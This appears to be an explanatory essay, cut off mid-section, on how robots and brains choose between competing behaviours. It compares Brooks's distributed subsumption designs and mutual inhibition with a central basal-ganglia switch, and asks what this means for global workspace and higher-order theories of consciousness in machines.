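# Distributed arbitration versus central broadcast in theories of consciousness

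## What is the problem of choosing an action, and what would make the choice central?

Action selection is the problem of deciding what to do next when several possible behaviours need the same body or the same resource. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have long studied it under names such as "behaviour switching" and "decision-making", and roboticists faced it too when they built machines with more than one task. In some designs, the competing behaviours block one another directly and no component chooses between them. Rodney Brooks's robots, built on his "subsumption architecture", a stack of parallel control layers, are a well-known example. In other designs, a single component receives signals from all the competing behaviours and selects one.

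This engineering choice bears on consciousness because of two families of theory. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to a limited store whose contents go out to many specialised processes at once. Higher-order theories tie it to a system's representation of its own mental states. Both can seem to describe a mind with a centre, and researchers now use both to assess artificial systems. Whether a system that settles its conflicts locally is a poor candidate for consciousness depends on what "central" means and on what exactly the theories require.

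### One body, several behaviours

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, write that the problem arises when two or more systems compete at the same moment for a resource that cannot serve them all. That resource is usually the body. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, working in the early twentieth century, called the motor nerve to a muscle the "final common path" because every reflex that moves the muscle has to go through it. In his experiments on dogs with severed spinal cords, stimulating the skin of the shoulder made the hind leg scratch, and a harmful stimulus to the foot made the same leg pull up. Both reflexes need the same hip muscle. When Sherrington applied the two stimuli together, the scratching stopped, and it resumed once he stopped stimulating the foot.

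A robot with a nearly flat battery might have a charger to its left, a sample to collect on its right, and an obstacle straight ahead. It would have to turn left to recharge, right to collect the sample, and either way to avoid the obstacle. Averaging the two turns would drive it into the obstacle. Sherrington saw the same difficulty in reflexes, because if two opposed reflexes simply added up at the muscle, the resulting movement would suit neither.

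Blending actions is sometimes reasonable. *Modelling natural action selection* (Prescott, Bryson and Seth, 2007) gives the example of a predator that heads between two birds in case one flies off. But it also reports that when Crabbe modelled simple situations of this kind, compromising between movements usually brought little benefit. Some behaviours don't conflict at all. A left turn takes the robot both round the obstacle and towards the charger, so the same movement serves avoidance and recharging. The robot cannot recharge and collect at the same time, however, so it has to choose between them.

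Choosing between behaviours requires a measure of how strongly each one is competing for control at that moment, usually called its salience. Salience depends on external conditions, such as whether a robot has a charger in view, and internal ones, such as the state of its battery. It also needs weighting, because even a faint sign of danger should interrupt a hungry animal's meal.

Suppose that recharging has a salience of 0.62 and collecting 0.60. Despite the narrow lead, a good selector should quickly give recharging full control of the wheels. Redgrave and colleagues call this clean switching. Collecting is still active, but it should not pull the steering to the right while the robot turns left, a fault they call distortion. As the battery fills, the salience of recharging falls. At 0.59 it drops below collecting, and the robot leaves the charger with hardly more charge than it had on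 arrival. A minute later the battery is low again and the robot turns back. Giving the current winner a bonus prevents this dithering. With a bonus of 0.10, recharging keeps control until its own salience falls below 0.50, by which time the battery has gained a useful amount of charge.

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, describe a real table-top robot in much the same position. It moves about a walled arena and uses a gripper to collect foil-covered cylinders that stand in for food. It has two internal quantities loosely modelled on hunger and fear. Hunger rises with time and falls when the robot deposits a cylinder in a lit corner; fear falls as the robot spends time in the arena. Five behaviours compete for control, including following a wall and picking up a cylinder. Each computes its own salience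 as a weighted sum of inputs, and the one in control receives an extra "busy" signal, which serves the same purpose as the bonus by letting that behaviour raise its own salience.

Most bodies have more than one part that actions can compete to control. The robot's gripper can close while its wheels turn, just as people can walk and chew gum, an example from Redgrave and colleagues. They also distinguish levels of selection: an animal's overall aim, the actions that serve it, and the muscle patterns that carry out those actions. A system might resolve conflicts differently at different levels, so whether a robot chooses centrally may depend on which choice is meant. Here it is the choice between goals, such as recharging and collecting.

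### Three senses of "central"

"Central" may refer to location. A robot can run all its behaviours on one processor, under a fixed rule by which avoidance blocks recharging and recharging blocks collecting. The choice then happens in one place, but each block is a separate link between two behaviours, so no single component handles all the conflicts. Because the order of priority never changes, nothing in the robot measures urgency. Small nervous systems provide a similar example. Redgrave and colleagues point to invertebrate circuits that switch from one behaviour to another after a slight change of input, although investigators cannot easily separate the parts that switch behaviours from the parts that control movement.

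"Central" may instead refer to a single component through which all conflicts pass. Every behaviour sends its bid there, and none can move the wheels unless that component selects it. An engineer could still spread this arbiter over several linked computers. The brain may contain a parallel, though for broadcast rather than arbitration. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes the neural version of global workspace theory, in which the workspace has a central function but is a widely distributed network of neurons. Nor does an arbiter have to compare urgencies. One that gave each requesting behaviour control of the wheels in turn, ten seconds at a time, would make a bad robot but would still be central.

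The remaining sense is that of a common currency, a shared scale on which a system can compare the importance of different goals. A central selector needs such a scale to pick the most urgent behaviour, but a system can also use one without a central selector. In one kind of network, every behaviour inhibits every other, and the more active it is, the more it inhibits the rest. A small lead then grows, because the leader weakens its rivals and they inhibit it less, until only one behaviour remains active. The network has compared the behaviours' activity on one scale without a separate component for comparing them, and the behaviours could be at opposite ends of the machine.

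Mutual inhibition can compare actions valued in a common currency without a central arbiter. Butlin and colleagues suggest that adjusting goals to changing needs may require a centralised architecture that integrates several sources of information about value. If so, centralisation is needed to pool that information rather than to compare the actions.

Arbitration is central when one component receives a bid from every competitor and grants control. In distributed arbitration, the competitors settle conflicts by interacting directly, and no single component handles them all. The jellyfish *Aurelia* is close to a pure case of distributed arbitration. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, describes its two nerve nets, one for swimming and one for feeding, which meet at eight small clusters of neurons around the animal. Activity in the feeding net can inhibit the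 swimming rhythm. The eight clusters do not amount to a central arbiter, and Prescott concludes that jellyfish and their relatives largely lack specialised machinery for selection.

Larger brains are harder to classify, partly because the answer depends on how closely one looks. Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, act as a central switch for systems that lie far apart, and that competition inside the switch runs on mutual inhibition. Arbitration would then be distributed within the basal ganglia but central for the brain as a whole, because the competing systems all send their bids for control there.

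### Arbitration and broadcast

Arbitration determines which behaviour controls the robot's wheels, whereas broadcast makes a content available to many processes that can each use it differently. If the robot broadcasts "charger to the left", the steering can turn towards the charger, the map can store its position, the planner can calculate whether the battery will last, and the reporting module can include it in a message to an operator.

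An arbiter can do its job without any of this. Prescott and colleagues point out that the selector in the foraging robot needs information only about how salient an option is, not about what it is. In the example, the selector receives 0.62 and 0.60, then permits one behaviour and blocks the other. Neither its inputs nor its outputs contain anything about a charger or a direction, and sending the numbers more widely would not add that information. An alarm of 0.9 that reaches every module is a scalar signal, which gives a magnitude without identifying what it refers to. It might make the whole robot hurry, but the map could not extract the charger's position from it.

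The reverse separation is just as easy to build. A shared memory could hold both "charger to the left" and "sample to the right" for every process to read, and the robot would still have to choose between them. If the memory has limited room, contents compete to get in, but getting in is different from controlling the wheels. "Obstacle ahead" might fill the memory while the recharging process steers the robot left.

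Two questions therefore sort the possible designs: whether arbitration is distributed or central, and whether the system broadcasts content.

| | No broadcast of content | Broadcast of content |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed arbitration | Behaviours block or inhibit one another directly. "Charger to the left" reaches only the behaviours wired to use it. | Behaviours block or inhibit one another directly. "Charger to the left" is also available to the map, the planner and the report module. |
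| Central arbitration | One component receives every bid and grants the wheels. It sends out permission and nothing about chargers. | One component receives every bid and grants the wheels. "Charger to the left" is available throughout the system, through that component or through another. |

### Consciousness, computation and indicators

A system is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be that system. Seeing a screen and feeling an itch are conscious experiences in this sense, but the brain's regulation of hormones is not. The philosopher Ned Block contrasts this with access consciousness. By his definition, which Butlin and colleagues quote, a state is access conscious if its content is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and can directly guide the agent's rational actions, including reports.

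That definition of access consciousness includes broadcast, so no experiment has to establish a link between the two. It leaves open how the agent chooses an action. For phenomenal consciousness, the link to broadcast is a hypothesis. The two kinds of consciousness may coincide, or even be one property under two descriptions, but people may also experience more at a given moment than they can access and report. Proponents of global workspace theory typically present it as a theory of access consciousness. Butlin and colleagues read it as a theory of phenomenal consciousness because that is the kind they want to investigate in machines, and the question about arbitration matters mainly on that reading.

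Applying a theory of the human brain to a robot requires a further assumption, here computational functionalism. In its simplest form, it holds that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Butlin and colleagues adopt a stronger version as a working hypothesis, on which the right computation is also necessary. If this is right, whether an arbiter occupies one chip or ten matters for consciousness only if the difference changes the algorithm. Two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different internal steps, and computational functionalism allows that only one of them is conscious. If two robots both turn left to the charger every time, one through mutual inhibition and the other through an arbiter and a broadcast, watching them drive would not settle whether they are alike in consciousness.

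Biological naturalists reject the assumption. They hold that consciousness needs a living, organic substrate, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that this would disqualify current AI systems entirely. On that view, no rewiring of the robot's arbitration could make it a candidate for consciousness. Even a computational functionalist has some reason to doubt that ordinary computers could be conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* observes that the right computation might be of a kind, such as analogue computation, that conventional hardware cannot perform.

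For those who accept computational functionalism, theories of consciousness yield indicators, which are properties that a credible theory treats as necessary for consciousness, or as part of a sufficient set, and that an investigator can look for in how a system works. Finding one should raise the investigator's credence that the system is conscious. The size of the increase depends on how closely the system matches the theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how likely computational functionalism is to be true. Butlin and colleagues list fourteen indicators, one of which mentions flexible responsiveness to competing goals. The list draws on rival theories, so it does not describe a single agreed design, and an indicator that matters a great deal on one theory may count for little on another. *AI and Consciousness* warns that such theories sometimes posit contradictory markers.

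A theory might require broadcast and leave arbitration open, in which case both designs in the right-hand column of the table would meet its requirement equally well. But if the required kind of broadcast cannot work without a central arbiter, only the design with both would do. The table leaves out self-monitoring, which higher-order theories emphasise, and on paper an engineer could add a monitor to any of the four designs. If a theory ties consciousness to broadcast or to self-monitoring, then, does it matter how the system settles conflicts between its goals?

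## How does a robot choose when no part of it is in charge?

In the mid-1980s, the dominant view in artificial intelligence was that a mobile robot needed separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that the sensing system had to turn raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world. The planner worked from that model and handled all the robot's goals before the robot moved.

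Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, divided the work by behaviour instead. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) introduced the subsumption architecture, in which each layer links sensors to motors and produces its own behaviour, such as avoiding objects or wandering. The memo includes the code for every module and wire he had built so far, so a reader can follow a conflict through the robot signal by signal.

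### Layers, wires and timers

Each layer consists of small processors called modules. A module is a finite-state machine, meaning it is always in one of a few named states and moves to another when a message arrives, a timer runs out, or a test on its stored values succeeds or fails. Eight states were enough for every module in Brooks's simulation.

Messages travel one way along wires, and the sender gets no acknowledgement. Each new message on a module's input overwrites the previous one, even if the module has not used it yet. Brooks reports that messages get lost quite often, but this does little harm when a fresh sonar reading follows a second later. The modules share no memory, so each can use only the information that arrives on its own wires.

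Higher layers interfere with lower ones at two kinds of junction. In inhibition, a wire ends on another module's output, and a signal on the wire blocks that output for a set time. In suppression, the wire ends on another module's input, and a signal on the wire replaces the usual messages for a set time. The receiving module treats the replacement just as it would treat the original.

Brooks built and debugged the lowest layer first, then left it unchanged and running while he added the next. If a higher layer breaks down or takes too long, its timers expire and the lower layer's commands reach the motors again. Prescott and Redgrave (1996), in *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems*, see a similar arrangement in the rat's defences against harm, where spinal reflexes withdraw a limb from something hot and midbrain systems add freezing, flight and attack. Brooks's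 layers were not perfectly separate. One output in the bottom layer, which reports whether the motors are busy, had no use until he added the third layer, and he admitted he was not completely happy about this.

### One conflict, wire by wire

Suppose the robot is heading for a point straight ahead, and a box stands slightly to the left of its route. Three modules produce different movement commands for the same wheels. The "pathplan" module in the third layer sends a heading towards that point. The "wander" module in the second layer produces a random heading every ten seconds. The "runaway" module in the first layer produces a command to retreat from anything too close.

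A suppression junction resolves the conflict between the goal and the random heading. The wire from pathplan leads to the heading input of a module called "avoid", and each message along it blocks wander's messages for 15 seconds. Wander keeps sending headings, but they are blocked at the junction. Pathplan sends a new heading after each completed movement, so the random headings never reach avoid as long as each movement takes less than 15 seconds.

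Information about the box arrives through another wire. Once a second, the sonar module sends out a map of nearby obstacles, and a module called "feelforce" treats every obstacle as pushing the robot away. The push falls with the fifth power of distance, so halving the distance makes it 32 times as strong. Feelforce adds the pushes together and sends the total to both runaway and avoid. Runaway would respond to a large total by driving the robot directly away from the box. Avoid adds the total to the goal heading, giving a direction that still leads forward but bends to the right.

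Both commands go to the motor module, where avoid's command suppresses runaway's for 1.5 seconds, so the robot curves past the box. If someone steps in front of the robot, a module called "collide" sends a halt signal along a separate wire, and the motors stop, no matter which layer sent the current command. Once the motors are idle, other modules measure how far the robot travelled, and pathplan calculates a new heading from there.

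The third layer needs several more junctions to start and finish a planned movement, though the complete set is small. A module called "grabber" stops the robot so that its sensors give steady readings before pathplan receives a new goal, and "straighten" turns the robot to face the right way at the end.

| Source of the signal | Where it acts | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoid | motor's command input | replaces runaway's command | 1.5 s |
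| pathplan | avoid's heading input | replaces wander's heading | 15 s |
| grabber | motor's halt input | stops the current movement | 0.5 s |
| grabber | wander's heading output | blocks random headings | 2 s |
| grabber | avoid's command output | blocks steering commands | 0.25 s |
| grabber | runaway's command output | blocks retreat | 2 s |
| straighten | collide's halt output | blocks emergency stops | 2.5 s |
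| straighten | motor's command input | replaces commands from lower layers | 1.5 s |

No module in the table receives a bid from every competitor. All movement commands go to the motor module, much as Sherrington's reflexes all end at the same muscle, but the motor module doesn't compare them. It carries out whatever command reaches it and ignores new ones until the current movement ends.

Most of these junctions enforce a fixed order of priority, so when the grabber module acts, the robot cannot dodge oncoming objects for two seconds, however fast they are moving. The avoid module instead adds the forces from the goal and the box, so the strength of each affects the result. Even the 1985 design therefore took some account of magnitude, though by blending two influences rather than choosing between them.

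Brooks saw an advantage in letting all the layers work at once, since the robot need not commit early to one goal. He also required that the importance of goals change with circumstances. His example is a robot inspecting railway track, which should get off the line when a train is coming. A subsumption robot can do this if a higher layer sends signals only when it detects a train. It is less suited to close decisions. If the recharging layer is above the collecting layer, the robot will leave a sample already within reach when its battery is just below the recharging threshold.

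### Allen, Herbert and Genghis

When Brooks wrote the memo, he had tested the first two layers and part of the third only in simulation, with errors of up to 5 per cent in every turn and forward movement. The physical robot, Allen, was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonars. Its control system ran on computers elsewhere in the laboratory. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes its later behaviour. With its lowest layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away. A third layer used the sonars to pick out distant places and steered towards them. Because the lower layers kept changing the robot's path, this layer had to track its actual movement and send down corrections.

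Herbert was a more ambitious robot, designed to wander into offices and take empty drink cans from desks. It had 24 small processors, 30 infrared sensors for nearby obstacles, a laser scanner and an arm. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, allowed no internal messages between the modules that generated its behaviour, so they had to coordinate by sensing the effects of one another's actions on the robot and its surroundings.

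The can-finding behaviour, for instance, drove Herbert until its arm lined up with a can, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started reaching when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can there, the hand still closed on it and the arm still pulled back. The way home also depended on the hand, because Herbert followed one set of navigation rules when its hand was open and another when it held a can.

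Herbert coordinated several behaviours without broadcasting any content. The scanner detected a can, but that information never reached the arm, which responded when the wheels stopped. It is less clear that arbitration was fully distributed. The behaviours sent their commands to a network that drove the motors according to a fixed order of priority. A critic could call that network a central arbiter, although it contained nothing that measured urgency. The evidence of how well the design worked is uneven. Brooks reported more than a hundred successful grasps, but only one run in which Herbert found a can, picked it up and brought it back.

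The published wiring of Genghis, a six-legged robot, makes its degree of centralisation easier to judge. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes 57 modules that exchange messages of no more than eight bits. Forty-eight of them are copies of the same eight modules, one set for each leg. Suppression and inhibition last only two ticks of a 0.04-second clock, so a module has to keep sending messages to keep control. A lower layer regains control less than a tenth of a second after a higher one stops sending, whereas in Allen one message could block an input for 15 seconds.

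Conflicts arise within a single leg. One module lowers the leg whenever it is up. A trigger signal causes another module to suppress that command and lift the leg, and a third then swings it forward. A module shared by all six legs adds up their forward and backward angles and sends every leg the same small correction to bring the total back to zero. When one leg swings forward, its own swing command suppresses the correction, while the other legs push back a little and move the robot forward.

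Another shared module sends the triggers. In one version it lifts three legs together every 1.2 seconds, and in another it lifts one leg every 0.4 seconds. Brooks calls the networks "completely decentralized" in his abstract, but the phrase in his conclusion, "very limited central coordination", is more accurate because Genghis has a central clock and a central sum. Neither receives bids from competing goals, so Genghis still has no central arbiter.

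The local rules kept the robot steadier on rough ground, even though no part of it held a model of the whole body. Over a single obstacle five centimetres high, modules that eased off a leg when it met too much force reduced the standard deviation of the pitch readings from 3.592 to 2.325. Adding two modules that responded to steep pitch reduced it to 1.921.

Genghis could also follow a slowly walking person. When infrared sensors detected the person's movement, a module that normally blocked the trigger signals to the legs let them through for a while. A steering module then shortened the backswing of the legs on the person's side, which turned the robot that way. Each leg received only a new stopping position, with no information about where the person was. Brooks notes that none of the messages to the legs referred to the task.

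### Learning to step without a central teacher

In that version, a programmer had written the stepping sequence. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (Maes and Brooks, 1990), a six-legged robot had to learn for itself when to move each leg. Each behaviour monitored whether it was active, which other behaviours were active and what feedback followed. It then used a local rule to work out from these correlations when its own activity was most likely to bring positive feedback and least likely to bring negative feedback.

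A switch on the robot's belly supplied the negative feedback. If a leg lifted while too many others were in the air, the body dropped and the switch closed. The signal did not identify which leg had caused the fall. But if a leg repeatedly lifted at the wrong moment, its lifting under those conditions became correlated with falling, and its rule then stopped it from lifting when they recurred. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, the initial flailing gave way to an alternating tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing.

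The experiment shows that a robot can learn to coordinate its behaviours without a component that monitors them all and works out which one caused a failure. Each leg learned separately from the same scalar feedback signal. However, all six legs served one goal, so the robot did not have to learn whether walking mattered more than recharging. The result is therefore weaker evidence about choosing between goals than about timing the parts of one behaviour.

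The rule also works better on some bodies than others. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor applied it to a simulated four-legged robot and found that the robot could not learn to coordinate its legs well enough to avoid ever falling. Four legs leave less room for error, since a slow walker that lifts two at once has only two left to stand on.

### Mutual inhibition

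Fixed priorities ignore how urgent each goal is, whereas a network of mutually inhibiting behaviours can compare urgency. Each behaviour has a salience *s* and an activity *x*, which determines whether it gets control. The activity of behaviour *i* changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + sᵢ − w · (sum of the other xⱼ)

and can never fall below zero. The first term makes activity fade, the second drives it up towards the behaviour's salience, and the third reduces it in proportion to the activity of all the rivals. The constant *w* sets how strongly they inhibit one another.

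Take recharging with a salience of 0.7, collecting with a salience of 0.6, and w = 2. Both activities start at zero. At first they rise almost together, with recharging slightly ahead. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what happens to its lead, D:

dD/dt = D + 0.1

The lead grows faster as it gets larger. After one unit of time, the activity is about 0.29 for recharging and 0.12 for collecting. After about 1.7 units, collecting falls to zero. Recharging, no longer inhibited, climbs to 0.7 and stays there, because the net push on collecting is now 0.6 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.8, which keeps collecting at zero.

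The outcome is different if the robot is already collecting when its battery runs down. Collecting then has an activity of 0.6 and recharging has none. The net push on recharging is 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.5, so recharging cannot start, even though it has the higher salience. It would take over only if its salience rose above 1.2 or the salience of collecting fell below 0.35.

This persistence has the same effect as the bonus that kept a robot at its charger in the earlier example, but here it is much too strong. If salience cannot exceed 1, recharging can never interrupt collecting while collecting remains at 0.6, and the robot may run out of power with a sample in its gripper. Weakening the inhibition to w = 1.1 helps, because recharging then needs only 0.66 to interrupt, so it succeeds at 0.7. But with w = 0.5, neither behaviour shuts the other down. They settle at about 0.53 and 0.33, and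 both continue to influence the steering.

A designer therefore has to tune the inhibition and include a link in each direction between every pair of behaviours. These links carry only activity levels, so the winning behaviour gains control of the wheels without making the charger's position available to anything else.

### Hormones for robots

Brooks's later robots did not rely on fixed priorities alone. His *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* describes Attila, a six-legged machine with 23 actuators and 150 sensors, which he intended for exploring other planets. Its legs coordinated their steps partly through mutual inhibition, following a pattern taken from research on stick insects. Brooks also added a system of global signals, modelled on hormones in lobsters, to determine which behaviours should be active.

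Any process on the robot can raise the level of a "condition", such as drowsiness or panic, on a scale from 0 to 15. Contributions from different processes add up, and by default the level falls by one unit every twelve seconds, so panic at level 15 takes three minutes to fade. The conditions determine the levels of artificial hormones, which Brooks gave names such as "adrenaline" and "sleepine". Each behaviour calculates its own activation from these hormone levels, and sometimes from other signals, and becomes active when the result passes a threshold. For example, after the robot has spent time on rough ground, a touch on its whisker is more likely to trigger a "fearful" response.

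Brooks insisted that Attila's hormone system was not centralised control, and he was right about arbitration, because each behaviour applied its own threshold and no component chose between them. However, the system added up hormone levels centrally, and Brooks described it as a global repository of state. Any behaviour could draw on this shared store, but it held only scalar signals, such as a level of adrenaline, and no content to broadcast.

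Some processes in an inactive behaviour kept receiving inputs and updating their internal state while the system blocked their outputs. The behaviour could therefore be up to date when it regained control.

When Brooks described the design, he had programmed only Attila's walking and low-level survival behaviours, so it had not yet been tested with a full set of competing goals. He expected that the number of conditions would have to stay small, because their interactions would otherwise become unwieldy, and that higher-level behaviours might need another way of settling conflicts.

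### What Brooks claimed about representation and consciousness

Brooks concluded in a 1985 memo that there is "no need for a central control module of a mobile robot". By 1990 he had extended the argument to central models of the world. He argued that a robot that senses its surroundings often enough needs no detailed internal copy of them, because "the world is its own best model".

Critics thought Brooks rejected representation altogether. His 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, did not directly define the word, as Jordanous (2020) points out in a historical review of the same name. Brooks later clarified that he objected to complete central models and explicit representations of goals, but accepted partial models for particular tasks.

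Brooks's laboratory had already built a robot with a map, Toto, which he describes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*. Toto wandered through a building and assigned a separate behaviour to each landmark it detected, such as a wall or a corridor. Links joined the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to send Toto to a particular place, activation spread through the links from that landmark to the one where the robot was, where it indicated which way to go next. Toto could plan a route even though no single component held the whole map or path.

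Brooks said much less about consciousness. In 1991 he wrote that he felt that "thought and consciousness are epiphenomena of the process of being in the world". He thought both would emerge as robots dealt with more complex surroundings, without engineers having to program them in, and that people would then see the same evidence of them in robots as they see in one another.

Brooks presented this as a feeling, and it is a prediction rather than an argument. It also depends on judging robots by their behaviour, and his own work gives some reason to distrust such judgments. He observed that Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps when it did neither. If observers can wrongly infer a map from behaviour, then behaviour alone is weak evidence for consciousness. These objections don't rule out a conscious subsumption robot, but Brooks did not explain which internal processes would make one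 conscious, as a theory of consciousness must.

### Why engineers moved to hybrid designs

Subsumption worked well for robots that had to react quickly with little computing power, but it was harder to extend. In 1990 Brooks listed problems he had yet to solve, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively and how to combine information from several senses when a task required it. A designer who adds a behaviour has to decide which existing signals it should block, and for how long. With three layers, that meant eight junctions, and each new layer adds signals that could conflict with the old ones.

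Planning was another difficulty. Whether a robot should head for a charger or a sample may depend on how far away each is, how long collecting the sample will take and whether the battery will last. An engineer can wire in fixed responses to particular combinations of these facts, but a planner can work out the consequences of a combination that nobody foresaw. A planner also makes it easier to give the robot a new task without rewiring it. But planners are too slow to catch every obstacle that moves into the robot's path.

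Many engineers therefore combined the two, and robots today often still separate fast control from slower planning. In a typical three-layer design of the 1990s, the bottom layer contains reactive skills such as following a wall or avoiding an obstacle. A sequencer above it switches sets of skills on and off to carry out a task, and a planner at the top reasons about goals, resources and deadlines. Brooks did not accept that such a mixture was necessary. He thought his own approach could eventually account for all of intelligence, though he called this an empirical question.

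A hybrid robot settles different conflicts in different components. The planner chooses between recharging and collecting, and the sequencer switches on the skills needed for that choice. An obstacle reflex can stop the wheels without input from either.

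## What does a central selector do, and does it broadcast anything?

Brooks's robots worked without a central arbiter, but none of them had many goals. The case for a central arbiter gets stronger as the number of competing behaviours grows. Redgrave and colleagues made this case for brains when they proposed that the basal ganglia act as a central switch. They also wrote that selection probably happens throughout the brain, much of it by direct interaction rather than through the switch.

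### Counting the connections

Part of their case for a central switch is a count of connections, which they took from the ethologist David McFarland and from Snaith and Holland. With full mutual inhibition, each of n behaviours needs a link to each of the other n − 1, so the network needs n(n − 1) links. Adding a behaviour takes 2n more, one to and one from each existing behaviour. With a central switch, each behaviour needs one link to send its bid to the switch and another to receive the result. The network then needs 2n links, and adding a behaviour takes two more.

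| Behaviours (n) | Links, mutual inhibition | Links, central switch | Added by a newcomer, mutual inhibition | Added by a newcomer, central switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 | 200 | 2 |

Mutual inhibition and a central switch need the same number of links to choose among three behaviours. With two behaviours, mutual inhibition needs fewer links, but with 100 it needs almost fifty times as many as the switch. Since nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, Redgrave and colleagues expect evolution to favour the design with fewer links when both do the same job.

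This count leaves out the proposed mutual inhibition inside the switch, but those links are short, so the switch still needs fewer long connections. Some distributed designs also need fewer links than the full network. An engineer could divide 100 behaviours into ten groups of ten, with mutual inhibition inside each group (900 links in all) and between the groups (90 links). The total of 990 links is a tenth of the number in the full network, though still about five times the number in the switch, and each group would need some way to bid as a unit.

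They also argue that a separate switch makes a system easier to change. When selection emerges from interactions among behaviours, improving one behaviour can disrupt the switching between the others. If the switch is separate, evolution or an engineer can change a behaviour without disrupting the switch.

### A switch that blocks by default

The proposed switch blocks all commands by default and releases only the winner. Systems that can command movements lie at all levels of the brain, and each has its own direct line to the motor regions. Neurons at the output of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the targets of those lines. The command systems also send signals, often along branches of the same lines, to the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. When one command has the strongest support, neurons in the striatum silence the output neurons that block it, and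 the command reaches the muscles along its direct line. The output neurons that block the other commands keep firing, or fire faster.

The command therefore never has to pass through the switch. Experiments on rats fit this arrangement. When researchers used drugs to remove the inhibition from a midbrain region that controls orienting, the rats seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and they bit it if they could. Yet they had no difficulty coordinating head and mouth to catch a moving object. The switch was stuck open, so something else must have been guiding those movements.

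The switch also seems able to work without the cortex. Redgrave and colleagues cite a review reporting that rats could still eat, groom and defend themselves after losing most of the forebrain. Damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupted these behaviours. Redgrave and colleagues infer that the switch originally served competing systems in the midbrain and that the cortex began using it later.

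If the striatum receives copies of whole commands, something has to extract their urgency, or salience. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that a population of neurons may encode a command's content in its pattern of activity and the command's salience in its overall intensity of firing. In the motor cortex of monkeys, overall intensity influenced when the animal moved rather than where. A switch that responded only to intensity could compare a bid to eat with a bid to flee without any information about food or danger. This was a conjecture in 1999, and Redgrave and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet established which aspect of the signals the basal ganglia use.

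### The switch in a robot

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, connected a computer model of this circuit to the cylinder-collecting robot described earlier. The published weights make it possible to follow the bids. Each perceptual signal is +1 if something is present and −1 if it is absent. The salience of wall-seeking is

0.25 − 0.12 × wall + 0.14 × object in gripper + 0.18 × fear

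Suppose fear is at 1, hunger is at 0, the gripper is empty and no wall is near. Wall-seeking bids 0.41, wall-following 0.20 and cylinder-seeking 0.18, so the robot looks for a wall. When it finds one, wall-seeking's bid drops to 0.17 and wall-following's rises to 0.44. Later, when fear has fallen to 0.2 and hunger has risen to 0.8, cylinder-seeking bids 0.59 and wall-following 0.27, so the robot leaves the wall to forage.

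These numbers enter the model of the basal ganglia, where each behaviour has an output unit that blocks it. The net input to that unit for behaviour *i* is

0.9 × (subthalamic activity summed over all behaviours) − (striatal activity for *i*) − 0.3 × (pallidal activity for *i*)

The subthalamic nucleus supplies the first term. It is an input structure of the basal ganglia that excites all the output units, so a strong bid from any behaviour tends to increase the blocking of all five behaviours. The second term reduces the blocking of behaviour *i* alone, and reduces it more when that behaviour's bid is stronger. The third term comes from the globus pallidus, which helps regulate the balance between the other two.

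When no behaviour is bidding for control, each output unit has an activity of 0.169, which is enough to block its behaviour completely. At zero activity the unit blocks nothing, and at half of 0.169 it lets the motor command through at half strength. The robot adds up the commands that get through from all five behaviours and sends the total to its wheels and gripper.

In five five-minute trials, 84 per cent of about 10,000 competitions ended in clean selection, with one behaviour fully released and the rest blocked. In another 10 per cent the release was partial, and in 6 per cent no behaviour won, usually because hunger and fear were both low. The robot completed repeated foraging trips. This success owed a good deal to its designers, who set the weights by hand and adjusted them while watching the robot. They also let the model settle fully before each movement, so the trials did not test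 whether the circuit could decide fast enough.

The model did worse when several behaviours had strong bids at once. In a simulation without the robot, selection became weak or distorted when two evenly matched bids both exceeded about 0.6. A robot with recharging at 0.62 and collecting at 0.60 would be at the edge of that region. Prescott and colleagues then raised every salience in the real robot by 0.4 and ran five more trials. The robot did not complete a foraging trip in any of them. About 14 times in each two-minute trial, it approached a cylinder, backed up to lower its gripper, lost sight of the cylinder and started searching again.

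Close competition alone cannot explain this failure. The average gap between the winner and its nearest rival was 0.173 in these trials, slightly wider than the 0.154 in the successful ones. Adding 0.4 to every bid would not have affected a selector that only picked the largest. But in this circuit, strong losing bids can partly release their own behaviours, and they also weaken the feedback that keeps the winner in control.

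### Too little dopamine and too much

Dopamine changes how strongly the striatum responds to the bids. In the model, a single number, λ, represents the background dopamine level and applies equally to every behaviour. Raising λ makes the switch release behaviours more readily. In their 2024 study, Prescott and colleagues tested the same robot at 18 levels of λ, with five two-minute trials at each, and ran 26 more trials at levels where the results were mixed. To succeed, the robot had to find and follow a wall while its fear was high, then deliver a cylinder to a lit corner.

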